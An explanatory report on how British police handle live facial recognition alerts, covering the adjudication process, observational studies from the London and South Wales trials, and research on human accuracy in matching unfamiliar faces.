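# From facial recognition alert to police stop: human checking and street-level decisions

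## What happens between a facial recognition alert and a police stop?

Live facial recognition (LFR) software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with pictures of people the police are looking for, while the passers-by are still close enough for an officer to reach. When the software rates two faces as sufficiently alike, it sends officers an alert. Officers then have to judge for themselves whether the two faces show the same person. If they think so, they have to find that person in the street and establish who they are.

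At least 13 British police forces had used live facial recognition (LFR) by December 2025, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) is the leading user. It first used LFR in 2016, ran trials until 2019 and made the technology fully operational in January 2020. By May 2026, the Met credited LFR with around 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024, Reuters reported in *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

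The Met currently follows a policy it adopted on 11 September 2024. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) described the procedure step by step and rejected a claim that the policy left officers too much discretion. The claimants plan to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*. The Metropolitan Police website lists the policy as under annual review, with the existing documents in force in the meantime. The closest outside look at the procedure is the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, for which Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six trial deployments in 2018 and 2019 from the control room and the street. Several steps have changed since then.

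### From the camera to the alert

Before a deployment, the police build a watchlist of images for the software to search. Reuters reported that the Met's watchlist held about 17,000 people in May 2026, and that most of the images came from police custody. Some people on the list are wanted by the courts, some are suspects in serious crimes, and some are living under court orders. Officers may only want to check that people in the last group are complying with their orders, so a correct alert can still end in a short conversation.

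The software turns each watchlist picture into a biometric template, a set of numbers that represents the features of the face. It does the same for each passer-by who enters the "zone of recognition", the area where the camera can get a reliable image of a face. This zone is usually smaller than the camera's full view. The software then compares the passer-by's template with those on the watchlist and produces a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the faces are. If the score exceeds a threshold that the police have set in advance, the software generates an alert.

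A lower threshold catches more of the people on the watchlist but also flags more people who are not on it. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's algorithm in 2023 and found an 89% chance that it would pick out someone on a watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, the chance of it wrongly flagging someone else was at worst 1 in 6,000. *Police use of facial recognition* reports these figures, which apply at the settings the Met uses and would be worse at others.

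The London trials used a threshold of 0.55. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), written for immigration checks at ports, require a threshold above 0.64 and describe 0.64 as the level that police forces now use. This may be a stricter standard, but if the software has changed since the trials, the two numbers can't be compared directly, because a score is meaningful only within the algorithm that produced it.

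Almost no one who walks past triggers an alert. When a person doesn't, the software immediately deletes their template and blurs their face in the footage that the police watch, so officers see only the faces that triggered an alert unblurred. The police delete the watchlist within 24 hours and the footage within 31 days, with some exceptions.

The blurring protects privacy, but it also prevents officers watching the footage from spotting a wanted person whom the software missed. They can correct only the software's false alerts.

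### Who judges the alert

The next step, which police guidance calls adjudication, is for a person to judge whether the alert is good enough to act on. Under the Met's policy, the LFR operator watches the footage live, makes sure the system is working properly and supports the officers outside. Specially trained engagement officers assess the two images, decide whether the match is "viable" and, if it is, decide whether to act on it.

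Whoever checks an alert is supposed to consider more than the likeness. The College of Policing, which writes national guidance for forces in England and Wales, names three kinds of factor in *Terminology* (2022). These are the person, who may be looking down or wearing a head covering; the conditions, such as glare or rain; and the algorithm's weaknesses.

Official documents differ slightly on who makes this judgement. The College of Policing defines adjudication as the engagement officer's task, with the operator helping as needed, but under its definition of a false alert, the operator decides. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) allows either to review the images but leaves the final decision to the engagement officer. The Home Office is firmest, requiring the engagement officer to make a separate decision even if the operator favours approaching the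 person, because the person who acts has to understand the legal basis for acting.

This is a change from the trials, at least on paper. In 2018 and 2019 the filtering happened mainly in the control room, where an operator compared the two images and decided "on the balance of probability" whether the match was more likely right than wrong. If the operator accepted it, the control room radioed a description to a team in the street. It is less clear how far the decision has moved in practice. When Reuters watched a deployment in Victoria, central London, in May 2026, the alert still went to an officer in the control van, and other officers made the approach.

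### The approach and the identity check

After accepting an alert, an officer may begin an engagement, the police term for approaching the person, whether or not the officer uses a legal power. Engagement should not follow automatically. A government submission published by the UK Parliament sets out three decisions for the officer, in order: whether the alert is reasonable, whether to engage, and only then what action to take, if any. The British Transport Police policy generally expects officers to engage if their review and a risk assessment support it, but rules out arrest, search or detention based on an alert alone.

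During the trials, officers were supposed to hand the person a leaflet, explain that they had set off an alert by walking through the area, and ask for a name to verify. Most people then showed an ordinary identity document. Officers carried mobile fingerprint scanners for those who did not, and if someone refused the scanner too, officers could arrest them and carry out further checks at a police station. Fussey and Murray saw deployments depart from this procedure in several ways.

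A correct alert may not lead to an arrest, even after an identity check confirms it. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). During the Victoria deployment, officers questioned one man briefly and let him go, then handcuffed the next man and took him away in a van, all within about half an hour. The police later explained that the first man's alert concerned court restrictions, not a warrant.

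Afterwards, the engagement officer tells the operator what happened. At Home Office deployments, the operator logs every alert, along with their own assessment of it, the decision on whether to engage, and the result.

### A face on a screen and a face in the street

This sequence includes two quite different comparisons of faces. At the screen, the officer compares a still from a video of somebody walking with another picture, usually a custody photograph, which may be old enough for the face to have changed. The officer has only these two pictures and the factors already mentioned to go on, and little time, because the person is walking away.

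An officer on the street has much richer information, because they can watch the person's face move, see it from the side, and ask questions. But the officer first has to pick the right person out of the crowd, using the camera image or a colleague's description, and a mistake at that point means stopping someone who never set off an alert. Only then can the officer compare the person with the watchlist picture and ask for a document or fingerprint to settle their identity if looking at their face isn't enough.

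The two comparisons can give different results. In February 2024, under the Met's previous policy, an alert near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to the watchlist entry for his brother. Holgate and Farbey record that the officers who stopped him doubted he was the man they wanted but still made him prove his identity.

### Right and wrong alerts, accepted and rejected

An alert is either right or wrong about the person, and officers either accept or reject it. That makes four possible outcomes, shown here with the College of Policing's labels.

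| | Officers accept the alert and stop the person | Officers reject the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **The person is on the watchlist** | The identity check confirms the match: a "confirmed true alert" | A sought person walks on; the record shows a "false alert" |
| **The person is not on the watchlist** | The identity check exposes the mistake: a "confirmed false alert" | An uninvolved person walks on; the record shows a "false alert" |

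Both cells on the right carry the same label. An officer who rejects an alert has decided from the pictures that they show two different people. To confirm this, someone would have to approach the passer-by and ask for identification, which rejecting the alert is meant to avoid. The person therefore leaves without an identity check, and the alert stays unverified. Checking later is also difficult, because national guidance tells forces to delete false alerts as soon as possible, and within 31 days at most.

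Fussey and Murray analysed 42 alerts from six trial deployments. Officers rejected 16 of them, and all 22 alerts that were settled by an identity check were among those officers had accepted. The Met's recent figures show far fewer rejections. The force counted 10 false alerts among more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. Officers spoke to six of those people, each for under five minutes, and did not stop the other four. Unless the police checked those four alerts in some other way, they were classed as false because an officer compared two pictures and decided they showed different people.

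An accepted alert can also stay unverified if officers cannot find the person. At a deployment in Oxford Circus in 2022, officers engaged with and arrested three people after alerts but could not find a fourth in the crowd, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus*. The table omits people on the watchlist whom the software misses, because they trigger no alert.

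### Vans, phones and handheld scans

Where an alert is sent affects who sees the images. In the older arrangement, it goes to a control van or control room, and the officers outside may have only a spoken description. The newer one, which *Police use of facial recognition* describes as the normal procedure, sends both images to officers on the ground, who can compare the watchlist picture with the person. The Met had already tried this in Romford, east London, in early 2019, with handheld devices that received alerts directly.

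Immigration checks at ports add a second reviewer. A police officer reviews the alert first. If that officer thinks it is a match, an immigration officer reviews it too. If they agree, the immigration officer sends a description to a colleague, who approaches the passenger. That colleague may be working from the description rather than the pictures the two officers reviewed.

Fixed cameras could increase the distance in a different way. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Met mounted cameras on lampposts and other existing structures in Croydon, south London, and made 173 arrests in 24 operations, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The Met plans to do the same in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Officers will monitor these cameras remotely, Computer Weekly reported, and the force will switch them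 on only when officers are in the area.

A handheld scan reverses the order of events, because the officer is already dealing with someone before using a phone to photograph them and search for a match. Forces call this operator-initiated facial recognition. South Wales Police and Gwent Police use it, and in February 2026 the Mayor of London confirmed a six-month Met pilot with around 100 devices, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). In *Live facial recognition*, the College of Policing treats it as "fundamentally different" from LFR because a human being has chosen whose face to submit. The distinction was less clear in Romford, where the devices that received alerts could also photograph people and search the watchlist, so street officers could look for matches without the control room.

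Retrospective facial recognition is used after a crime and starts from a stored image, such as a still from a security camera. The software lists the most similar faces in a database of custody photographs. A trained operator then decides whether any of them is a match, and an investigator makes further checks before acting. With live facial recognition (LFR), an officer must judge one suggested match before the person is too far away to stop.

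## What did researchers see when they watched officers respond to alerts?

Two academic teams watched British police officers make that judgement and recorded the results. Both worked during the first trials, between 2017 and 2019, when the software was less accurate than it is now. Their studies are still the most detailed public account of how officers get from an alert to a stop, because police statistics include the result of an alert but not the officers' discussion in the van.

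In London, the sociologist Pete Fussey spent more than 50 hours observing the last six of the Met's ten trial deployments. Two took place at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford in summer 2018, two in Soho that December and two in Romford in early 2019. Fussey spent most of the time in the control room with the officers who judged the alerts, but he also attended briefings and talked to the teams on the street. Daragh Murray handled the legal analysis. Fussey and Murray logged the alerts themselves and checked their counts with the Met's technical evaluators. A research council, rather than the police, funded their work.

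A Cardiff University team studied South Wales Police from May 2017 to March 2018, after the Home Office made an independent evaluation a condition of funding the trial. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) draws on observation in the vans, the software's output files, the operators' logbooks and a questionnaire. The two teams compared notes only after collecting most of their data. Their joint article, *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (Fussey, Davies and Innes, 2020), reports 35 hours of observation in Wales across seven deployments. The hours listed in the Cardiff report's appendix add up to slightly more.

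### Forty-two alerts in London

The London software produced 46 alerts over the six deployments. Fussey and Murray set four aside. Three came before any officers were outside to respond, and one was a repeat alert on a person officers had already stopped that afternoon. Of the other 42, officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and checked the identity of the remaining 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

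| Deployment | Alerts analysed | Rejected | Accepted, but person lost | Checked: wrong person | Checked: right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
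| **Total** | **42** | **16** | **4** | **14** | **8** |

These counts leave out people whom officers stopped for avoiding the cameras.

When officers accepted an alert and managed to check it, they were wrong nearly two times in three. Fussey and Murray call the judgement of these officers, whose job was to catch the software's mistakes, "extremely unreliable". The software's own error rate is a separate figure, which people calculate in several competing ways. A full test of the officers' judgement would also credit them for the wrong alerts they caught, but nobody checked the 16 people they let go.

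Officers accepted the first seven alerts they were able to act on, and six were wrong. They first rejected an alert midway through the third deployment, when the software matched a passer-by to a picture of a much older woman. From that one onwards, they rejected 16 of 35 alerts. They checked 15 people in the same period, and seven were correctly matched. Fussey and Murray saw officers grow more confident in their own judgement as the trials went on. That may explain the change, but the Met also brought in better cameras for Romford, used much longer watchlists after Stratford and moved to a less crowded place, so it can't be attributed to practice alone.

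Three of the 16 rejections needed no skill because the software had matched people of different sexes or ethnicities. The harder cases show up in the similarity scores, which Fussey and Murray list for every alert in Soho and Romford. At those four deployments, where the threshold for an alert was 0.55, all nine people whom officers wrongly stopped had scored 0.60 or less, while six of the eight correct matches had scored 0.61 or more. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops but would also have missed two people who were on the watchlist. Seventeen checks are too few to choose a threshold by, but they show that the number of wrong stops depends heavily on which alerts officers have to judge.

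Even a correct match could be a poor reason for a stop. One person in Romford was on the watchlist for a matter that the courts had already dealt with, and officers let them go. In Soho, a correctly matched person said that the courts had already dealt with the offence on the watchlist, and officers arrested them for a lesser one. Officers also arrested a person in Soho whom the software had matched wrongly, after a fingerprint check showed that they were wanted for something else.

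### The presumption to intervene

At every briefing Fussey observed, officers heard that an alert was not enough to identify anyone. But when they were in doubt or disagreed, they usually tried to stop the person. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene" and attribute it as much to how officers organised the work as to any individual's attitude.

Control-room officers sometimes radioed out a description while they were still comparing the two pictures. This made sense because the person was walking away and the street team could start looking in the meantime. But every time they did this, officers tried to stop the person, even when the control room later decided that the pictures didn't match. During the first Romford deployment, a street team went looking for a woman in a black coat with a fur hood. They couldn't find her, and the control room later concluded that she was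 probably not the person on the watchlist. If they had found her sooner, she would have had to prove who she was because of an alert that the control room later rejected. Fussey and Murray wanted control rooms to make clear whether a message meant "watch this person" or "stop this person".

According to Fussey and colleagues, London officers also settled every disagreement over an alert in favour of stopping the person, while South Wales officers did not. At the second Romford deployment, officers in the van were split over an alert that had scored 0.56. They radioed it through anyway, and it became a working rule that the team would try to make the stop if opinion in the van was divided.

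One incident in Soho makes the presumption harder to dismiss as bad practice. Two officers were watching the same screen when an alert came in. One studied the pictures and decided that they probably showed different people, because of an apparent age difference. By then the other had left the van and stopped the person. An identity check confirmed the match, the only one confirmed that day. Fussey and Murray warn against drawing a lesson from this, because the same haste would probably have been a mistake with the day's other alerts. Their warning is fair, but the officer who took time to compare the faces was still wrong.

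### Phones for the street team

In Stratford and Soho, the Met gave street officers tablets, but these often failed and few officers used them. In Romford it replaced the tablets with phone-sized devices, which officers used extensively. Each alert now reached officers on the street at the same time as the control room. The new devices listed possible matches from the highest score down. They applied no threshold, so the list also included people on the watchlist who had scored below 0.55 and would never have triggered an alert in the van.

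The Met intended the phones partly as a second check. The control room would decide first, and then an officer on the street would compare the watchlist picture with the person before stopping them, which should have reduced wrong stops. But during the second Romford deployment, street officers made the decisive choice to stop someone at least five times, mostly while the control room was still deliberating. They never turned down a stop the control room wanted, but they frequently overruled its decisions not to stop someone. Three of the five people stopped were misidentified. One was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform, whom plainclothes officers stopped before the control room rejected the alert.

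A second reviewer prevents wrong stops only if both reviewers have to agree. In Romford, either reviewer could start a stop, so the second reviewer added another way for a stop to happen.

The street officers were right twice, however. Once, they arrested someone after control room staff had rejected the alert, which had a score of 0.56. The other time, they stopped a wanted person while officers in the van were still discussing the pictures. Counting the Soho incident, three of the eight correct matches in London came from officers who ignored the control room or didn't wait for it. Control room staff had rejected one of those three people and were leaning towards rejecting another. They may well have wrongly rejected some of the 16 people whom nobody checked.

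### Failed radios and ten-hour waits

Officers had very little time to decide, and equipment failures often left them with even less. On 17 December 2018, the radio and the tablets both failed just as an officer in the Soho van received an alert. The officer leaned out of the van to try the radio again, gave up and ran after the person, who had already crossed most of Leicester Square. It was the wrong person, and when the officers compared the two pictures afterwards, they saw that the eyes were different colours and that only the face on the watchlist had moles.

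The next day, a camera caught a man's face at the bottom of the frame, so his clothes were out of view. The control room could tell the street team only that he was in his twenties and had blond hair, and they never found him among the pre-Christmas crowds. In Cardiff, the camera picked out a cyclist but the picture didn't show the bicycle, so the officers outside couldn't understand how the person had vanished so quickly.

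Where officers stood also affected how long control room staff had to compare the faces. In Stratford, officers waited directly beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them, so a person who triggered an alert reached them within seconds. Standing further away would have given the staff more time, but the street team would have been more likely to lose the person. Fussey and Murray argue that the police should accept that risk, because most of the people they stopped had been misidentified.

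Most of the time, though, nothing happened. The second Stratford deployment lasted ten hours and produced one alert, late in the afternoon, which matched a woman to a watchlist entry for serious firearms offences. The people in the van went from boredom to a rush of activity. The officers outside were too close to the cameras to react before she walked into the shopping centre. She was found again on security cameras, and an identity check showed that she was the wrong person. Fussey and colleagues suggest that after hours of tedium a rare alert "offers relief through an invitation to action". This is plausible, but nobody has measured it in these settings. The seriousness of the offence could also have prompted the rush. Some operators did take the listed offence into account when judging a match, although it has no bearing on what a person looks like.

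The briefings may also have made officers too trusting of the software. At one briefing, on the day of the first Stratford deployment, an officer described it as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Taken literally, this meant the software would not miss anyone on the watchlist, but it left open how many other people it would flag by mistake. Officers then checked four people that day, and all four were the wrong person. Fussey and Murray heard fewer claims like this at later deployments, and they found that the software's operators had always taken a more cautious view.

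### Cardiff's 2,632 alerts

South Wales Police first used live facial recognition at a major event in the summer of 2017, over four days around the Champions League final in Cardiff. The software produced 2,632 alerts, and operators accepted 78 of them, or 3%.

Operators did not necessarily examine and reject the other 2,554 alerts. Some kept careful logbooks, but others wrote down very little. At the three events where the force mainly used its first version of the software, Davies and colleagues could not establish what operators had decided about 654 of 2,710 alerts. The total for the final also includes 367 alerts for police officers, whose pictures the force had loaded to test whether the software would find them.

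Many of the watchlist pictures were poor. Some came from social media or surveillance and showed people squinting, smiling or tilting their heads. Fifteen people on the watchlist accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts. The software also performed poorly with crowds. One alert reached the screen 90 seconds after the camera had recorded the person, and an operator called the system "operationally useless".

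Under these conditions, operators became bored and frustrated and stopped trusting the alerts. Fussey and colleagues describe one operator who grew visibly more sceptical after a run of bad alerts, even though colleagues elsewhere in the city were finding and arresting people that same day. The operator was reacting to events in one van rather than the system's overall performance. But the 31 operators who answered a questionnaire from Davies and colleagues after the event were much more positive. Four in five rated the experience 4 or 5 out of 5, and all felt confident about using the system again.

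The force later installed a better version of the software, limited its watchlists to good custody photographs and raised the threshold. Operators then saw far fewer alerts and accepted a larger share. At three Six Nations rugby matches in early 2018, they accepted 22 of the 48 alerts.

In the Cardiff study, a "true positive" is an alert that the operator accepted, whether or not anyone confirmed it. For the rugby matches, new logbooks also recorded what happened next. Of the 22 people whose alerts operators accepted, officers stopped and arrested five and stopped another seven who turned out to be the wrong person. The outcome for the other ten is unclear or missing. So where the result is known, seven of the 12 accepted alerts were wrong, close to London's 14 out of 22. Both samples are small, but they give no reason to think that Welsh operators were better at comparing faces. The operators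 at the final rejected so many alerts because a large number were obviously wrong.

An accepted alert was also less likely to lead to a stop in South Wales because there was often nobody available to make one. Street teams were called away to other duties, and operators sometimes didn't know where they were. At a boxing match in October 2017, an operator wanted officers to check a woman's identity, but no team was available.

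### How much does the software decide?

Davies and colleagues concluded that "automated facial recognition" was the wrong name for what they had seen, and suggested "assisted" instead. The joint article argues more broadly that the software can't settle who is a suspect, because police officers choose the watchlist, set the threshold, position the cameras and judge each alert. When the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in 2020, it objected that officers had too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where the cameras went. Fussey and colleagues point out that officers also use discretion when they decide whether to believe an alert, which the court's criticism did not cover.

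Fussey and colleagues also argue that the software changes where suspicion begins. An officer who recognises a wanted person in the street starts from their own memory. With LFR, the officer starts from a suggestion that a passer-by may be a particular suspect, then looks for reasons to agree or disagree. They call this "framing and priming".

The researchers link this to a distinction the sociologist David Matza drew in 1969 between two ways police identify suspects. With incidental suspicion, they start from a crime and work out who could have committed it, while with bureaucratic suspicion, they start from people they already know about. Watchlists made from custody photographs build in bureaucratic suspicion. In South Wales, the force loaded pictures of people it suspected of stealing phones at concerts, in case they turned up at another one. In Soho, officers tried to add local "characters"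 with a reputation for antisocial behaviour. If the police have paid more attention to some groups than to others in the past, the watchlist will reflect that, however carefully an officer judges each alert.

Officers rejected more than a third of the London alerts, which is strong evidence that they make real decisions. The evidence for priming is weaker. Trainers in South Wales told operators to ignore the similarity score and look at the faces, but observers heard operators read high scores aloud. In London, a high score tipped several decisions towards a stop. At the Welsh rugby matches, operators were more likely to accept alerts with higher scores, but pairs of faces with higher scores also tend to look more alike, so an operator who never looked at the score would have shown the same pattern.

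Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* describes the presumption to intervene as a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. That could be right, but the London incidents have other possible explanations. Officers may stop someone despite doubting the match because they think missing a violent suspect is worse than delaying a stranger for a few minutes. They may also radio early because they are about to lose sight of the person. Researchers cannot separate these motives from trust in the software just by watching officers work. They need experiments in which people judge the same faces but receive different suggestions from the machine.

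The Met saw a draft of Fussey and Murray's report and had the chance to correct errors and reply, but chose not to reply. South Wales Police was more welcoming of the Cardiff study. Richard Lewis, speaking for the force, said the study offered a "balanced perspective", according to BBC News' *Police facial recognition 'needs considerable investment'*.

### Evidence since the trials

The most substantial later research on frontline officers used interviews rather than observation. In *Policing faces* (2021), Urquhart and Miranda interviewed 26 frontline officers from two unnamed British forces in 2018 and 2019. Most were sceptical of facial recognition. One sergeant who had seen it in use called it "pretty terrible". Others thought it too expensive, or saw little need for it because they already carried fingerprint scanners and knew most local offenders by sight. Many worried about privacy.

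These views are much less confident than the early London briefings, and they suggest that officers don't start out with blind faith in the software. But many of the officers interviewed had not used the technology, and one admitted not knowing whether it worked as it does in Hollywood films. An officer who distrusts facial recognition in general can still stop someone when an alert comes in.

Fussey and Murray's 2025 book, *Facial Recognition Surveillance*, draws on what its publisher calls "rare ethnographic access" to police deployments. It treats the software, the officers and the setting as a single system that can change how the police deal with the public. But when Computer Weekly reviewed the research on officers and LFR in late 2025, the direct observations it cited of officers handling alerts still came from the 2019 report and the joint article.

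Police practice has changed since then. ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) reported that the force stopped using LFR after the 2020 ruling and announced its return in April 2023. Officers on the ground now normally receive both pictures, so they no longer have to find someone from a description of a black coat. Giving engagement officers the main say over whether to act should prevent the confusion in Romford over who was in charge, but it leaves the decision with the people who overruled the control room there and have the least time to decide.

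Wrong alerts have become much rarer, but officers still spoke to six of the ten people the Met's system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025. In the 2018 and 2019 trials, they stopped 14 of the 30 people wrongly flagged, if every rejected alert really was wrong. These figures give no sign that officers have become better at catching the software's mistakes, although ten cases are too few to prove much. The comparison is also unfair to today's officers, because with better software and a stricter threshold, the remaining wrong matches are likely to look more convincing.

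Journalists have watched recent deployments, as Reuters did in Victoria in May 2026, but a reporter who sees a few stops can't tell how often officers reject alerts or whether they are right to. No comparable study of today's systems appears to exist. Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens told a House of Lords committee in 2021 that the police should monitor how often and in what circumstances officers depart from the software's suggestion, Computer Weekly reported. Operators' logs from Home Office deployments should already contain much of this information.

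## How accurately can an untrained person judge a face match?

An officer who checks an alert has to decide whether two pictures of unfamiliar faces show the same person. Psychologists call this face matching, and it is harder than most people expect. People get 10% to 20% of pairs wrong even with clear photographs from the same day, according to *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, and conditions at an LFR deployment are usually worse.

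Most of the evidence comes from students, members of the public and passport staff. Few experiments have tested ordinary police officers, and none of the main ones used alerts from live deployments.

### Why strangers' faces are difficult

People can recognise someone they know from a blurred picture, at an odd angle or after a haircut. In one experiment that Davis (2007) describes in a doctoral thesis on security-camera evidence, students recognised lecturers from their own department 90% of the time in poor-quality video. Another experiment paired security-camera stills with good photographs. Viewers who knew the people accepted about 93% of the pairs that showed the same person and rejected 91% of the pairs that showed different people. When the people were strangers, viewers accepted 76% of the matching pairs and rejected about 55% of the mismatched ones.

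The usual explanation is that seeing someone often teaches you how their face changes with the light, the angle and their expression. With only two pictures of a stranger, you can't tell which differences come from the face and which from the camera, so you compare the images themselves. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* reviews experiments by Ahmed Megreya and Mike Burton that support this. People who were good at matching strangers' faces were usually also good at matching them upside down, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82 (1 would be perfect). But their scores with strangers' faces poorly predicted how well they matched familiar ones.

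Viewers also rely heavily on hair and the outline of the head. In an experiment with line-ups of photographs, people were 84% accurate when they saw whole faces, 73% when a mask hid the eyes, nose and mouth, and 49% when they saw only those features. The photographs were taken on a single day, so nobody's hair had changed. When a police officer compares a passer-by with an old custody photograph, the person's hair may have changed since it was taken.

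### Testing people with pairs of photographs

A face-matching test has to measure both how often a viewer accepts same-person pairs (the hit rate) and how often they accept different-person pairs (the false acceptance rate). Someone who answered "same" every time would have a perfect hit rate but would also accept every different-person pair.

In *The Glasgow Face Matching Test*, Burton, White and McNeill (2010) introduced a test that researchers now use widely. They photographed 304 volunteers in various poses with two cameras. Using only forward-facing pictures with neutral expressions, they made 168 pairs of photographs taken about 15 minutes apart. Half the pairs showed the same person twice, and half showed two people who looked alike.

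The 300 people who took the test had no time limit and averaged 89.9%. They correctly accepted 92% of the matching pairs and wrongly accepted 12% of the non-matching pairs. Individual scores ranged from 62% to 100%, and guessing would produce 50%. Burton and White's team then made a short version from the 40 hardest pairs, and a new group of 194 young adults averaged 81.3% on it.

These photographs are much easier to compare than a custody picture and a still from a street camera. *GFMT2* (White, Guilbert and colleagues, 2022) introduced a harder version with varied head angles, expressions and camera distances, to make the test more like everyday identification. Average accuracy on laboratory tests now ranges from 60% to 90%, depending on the test (*Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, 2026), so no single error rate describes how well people match faces.

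### People who check faces for a living

Passport officers who match faces every day did no better than the public on the short Glasgow test. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested staff at the Sydney passport office, who had been in the job for more than eight years on average. The thirty who took the Glasgow test averaged 79.2%.

In another test, 27 officers and 38 students compared new photographs of people with pictures from two years earlier or with their official identity photographs. The two groups together accepted only 71% of the same-person pairs but rejected 89% of the different-person pairs. Officers took much longer than students to decide, but this gave them only a small advantage in one of the test's four conditions.

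Passport officers with more years in the job were no more accurate in any of the tests. White and colleagues suggest that this is because officers rarely find out whether they were right. Accuracy varied widely between individuals, however, with some officers making no mistakes and others scoring below 70%.

There is less evidence about police officers. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* reports that German Federal Police officers who check passports also make mistakes and vary widely in ability. The largest recent police sample comes from *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (Ramon and Vowels, 2026), which drew volunteers from the whole Berlin force of about 18,000 officers and used real police images in some tests. But it analysed only the 270 volunteers who completed every test, and a quarter of them qualified as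 super-recognisers, people with exceptional face recognition ability, so the sample is a poor guide to the average officer. Until someone tests a random sample of officers, the passport results are probably the best estimate, because they come from working staff whose job includes matching faces.

### Matching a living person to a photograph

An officer who stops someone can compare the live person with the watchlist picture. In the best-known experiment on this task, Richard Kemp, Nicola Towell and Graham Pike tested experienced cashiers in a supermarket in 1997. They gave student shoppers payment cards with a small photograph and asked the cashiers to check whether each card belonged to the person using it. Times Higher Education reported that 44 students took part and that the cashiers accepted half of the fraudulent cards.

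The cashiers knew that some of the cards would be false, but they accepted 64% of those with a photograph of a look-alike, according to Davis, and 34% of those with a photograph of someone who merely shared the shopper's race and sex. They wrongly refused only 7% of genuine cards. The photographs were just two centimetres across, which must have made matching harder, and a cashier who challenges an honest customer embarrasses the shop. Police officers have different incentives, but these can also favour accepting a match, since an officer who rejects one may be letting a suspect go.

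People did better in later experiments without the pressures of the checkout, but they still made many mistakes. In *Matching Faces to Photographs* (Megreya and Burton, 2008), viewers who compared a living person with a single photograph were right about 85% of the time, no more often than when they compared two photographs.

At the Sydney passport office, White and Kemp's team had 34 students approach officers' desks with numbered cards. An officer typed in the number, and a photograph of either the student or a similar-looking student appeared on a laptop for ten seconds. The students couldn't see the screen, so their behaviour couldn't reveal whether the photograph was theirs. Officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones.

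| Task | People tested | Same person, wrongly rejected | Different people, wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs from the same day (full Glasgow test) | 300 members of the public | 8% | 12% |
| The 40 hardest Glasgow pairs | 194 young adults | 20% | 18% |
| Two photographs, usually years apart | 27 passport officers and 38 students | 29% | 11% |
| Living person and a photograph a few days old | 30 passport officers | 6% | 14% |
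| Living person and a small card photograph of a look-alike | Supermarket cashiers | 7% | 64% |

The passport officers' task was easier than a street stop in two ways. The genuine photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each false one from just 17 students of the same sex. An officer on the street may have to compare a custody picture from years ago with a passer-by whom software picked out because they resemble it.

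An officer can also watch the person's face move and see it from several sides, but this may help less than it seems. Davis found mixed evidence on whether movement helps people identify strangers. *CCTV on Trial* (Valentine and Davis, 2009) reports that people comparing someone in the room with moving video made many mistakes even in the best conditions. Officers' main advantage over the people in these experiments is that they can ask for a document or a fingerprint.

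### The look-alike problem

In most face-matching tests, a researcher looks through a small collection of pictures for two people who look alike, but facial recognition software can search millions. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how searching on that scale affects the person checking the results. For each Australian passport photograph they used, commercial software found the eight most similar faces among more than a million others. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older passport photograph of the person being searched for. Participants had to find that photograph or decide that it wasn't there.

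Untrained people got 47.6% of the lists right and passport reviewers got 48.1%, although the reviewers checked about 60 such lists a day at work. A small group of specialist examiners did considerably better. The correct photograph was missing from half of the lists, so a participant who always answered "not there" would have scored 50%. The reviewers often picked the right face out of eight, so they weren't guessing, but they made enough false identifications and misses to bring their overall score below 50%.

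The task was difficult partly because participants had to consider eight faces. The photographs of adults were also taken nearly ten years apart on average. But participants often picked someone from a list that didn't contain the right person, which neither the age gap nor a changed appearance can explain. White and colleagues argue that the software had found more convincing look-alikes than human researchers find in small collections.

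LFR selects look-alikes even more strictly than the Glasgow test, where each look-alike was one of the closest among about 300 people. The Met's worst-case rate is one false alert per 6,000 passers-by with 10,000 images on the watchlist, which is one for every 60 million pairs of faces the software compares.

Some false alerts are easy to reject because software and people don't always agree about which faces are similar. In London, for example, some false alerts paired people of different sexes or ethnicities. But better software should make these obvious mistakes rarer, and an officer who is 90% accurate on the Glasgow test can't expect to be 90% accurate on the false alerts that remain.

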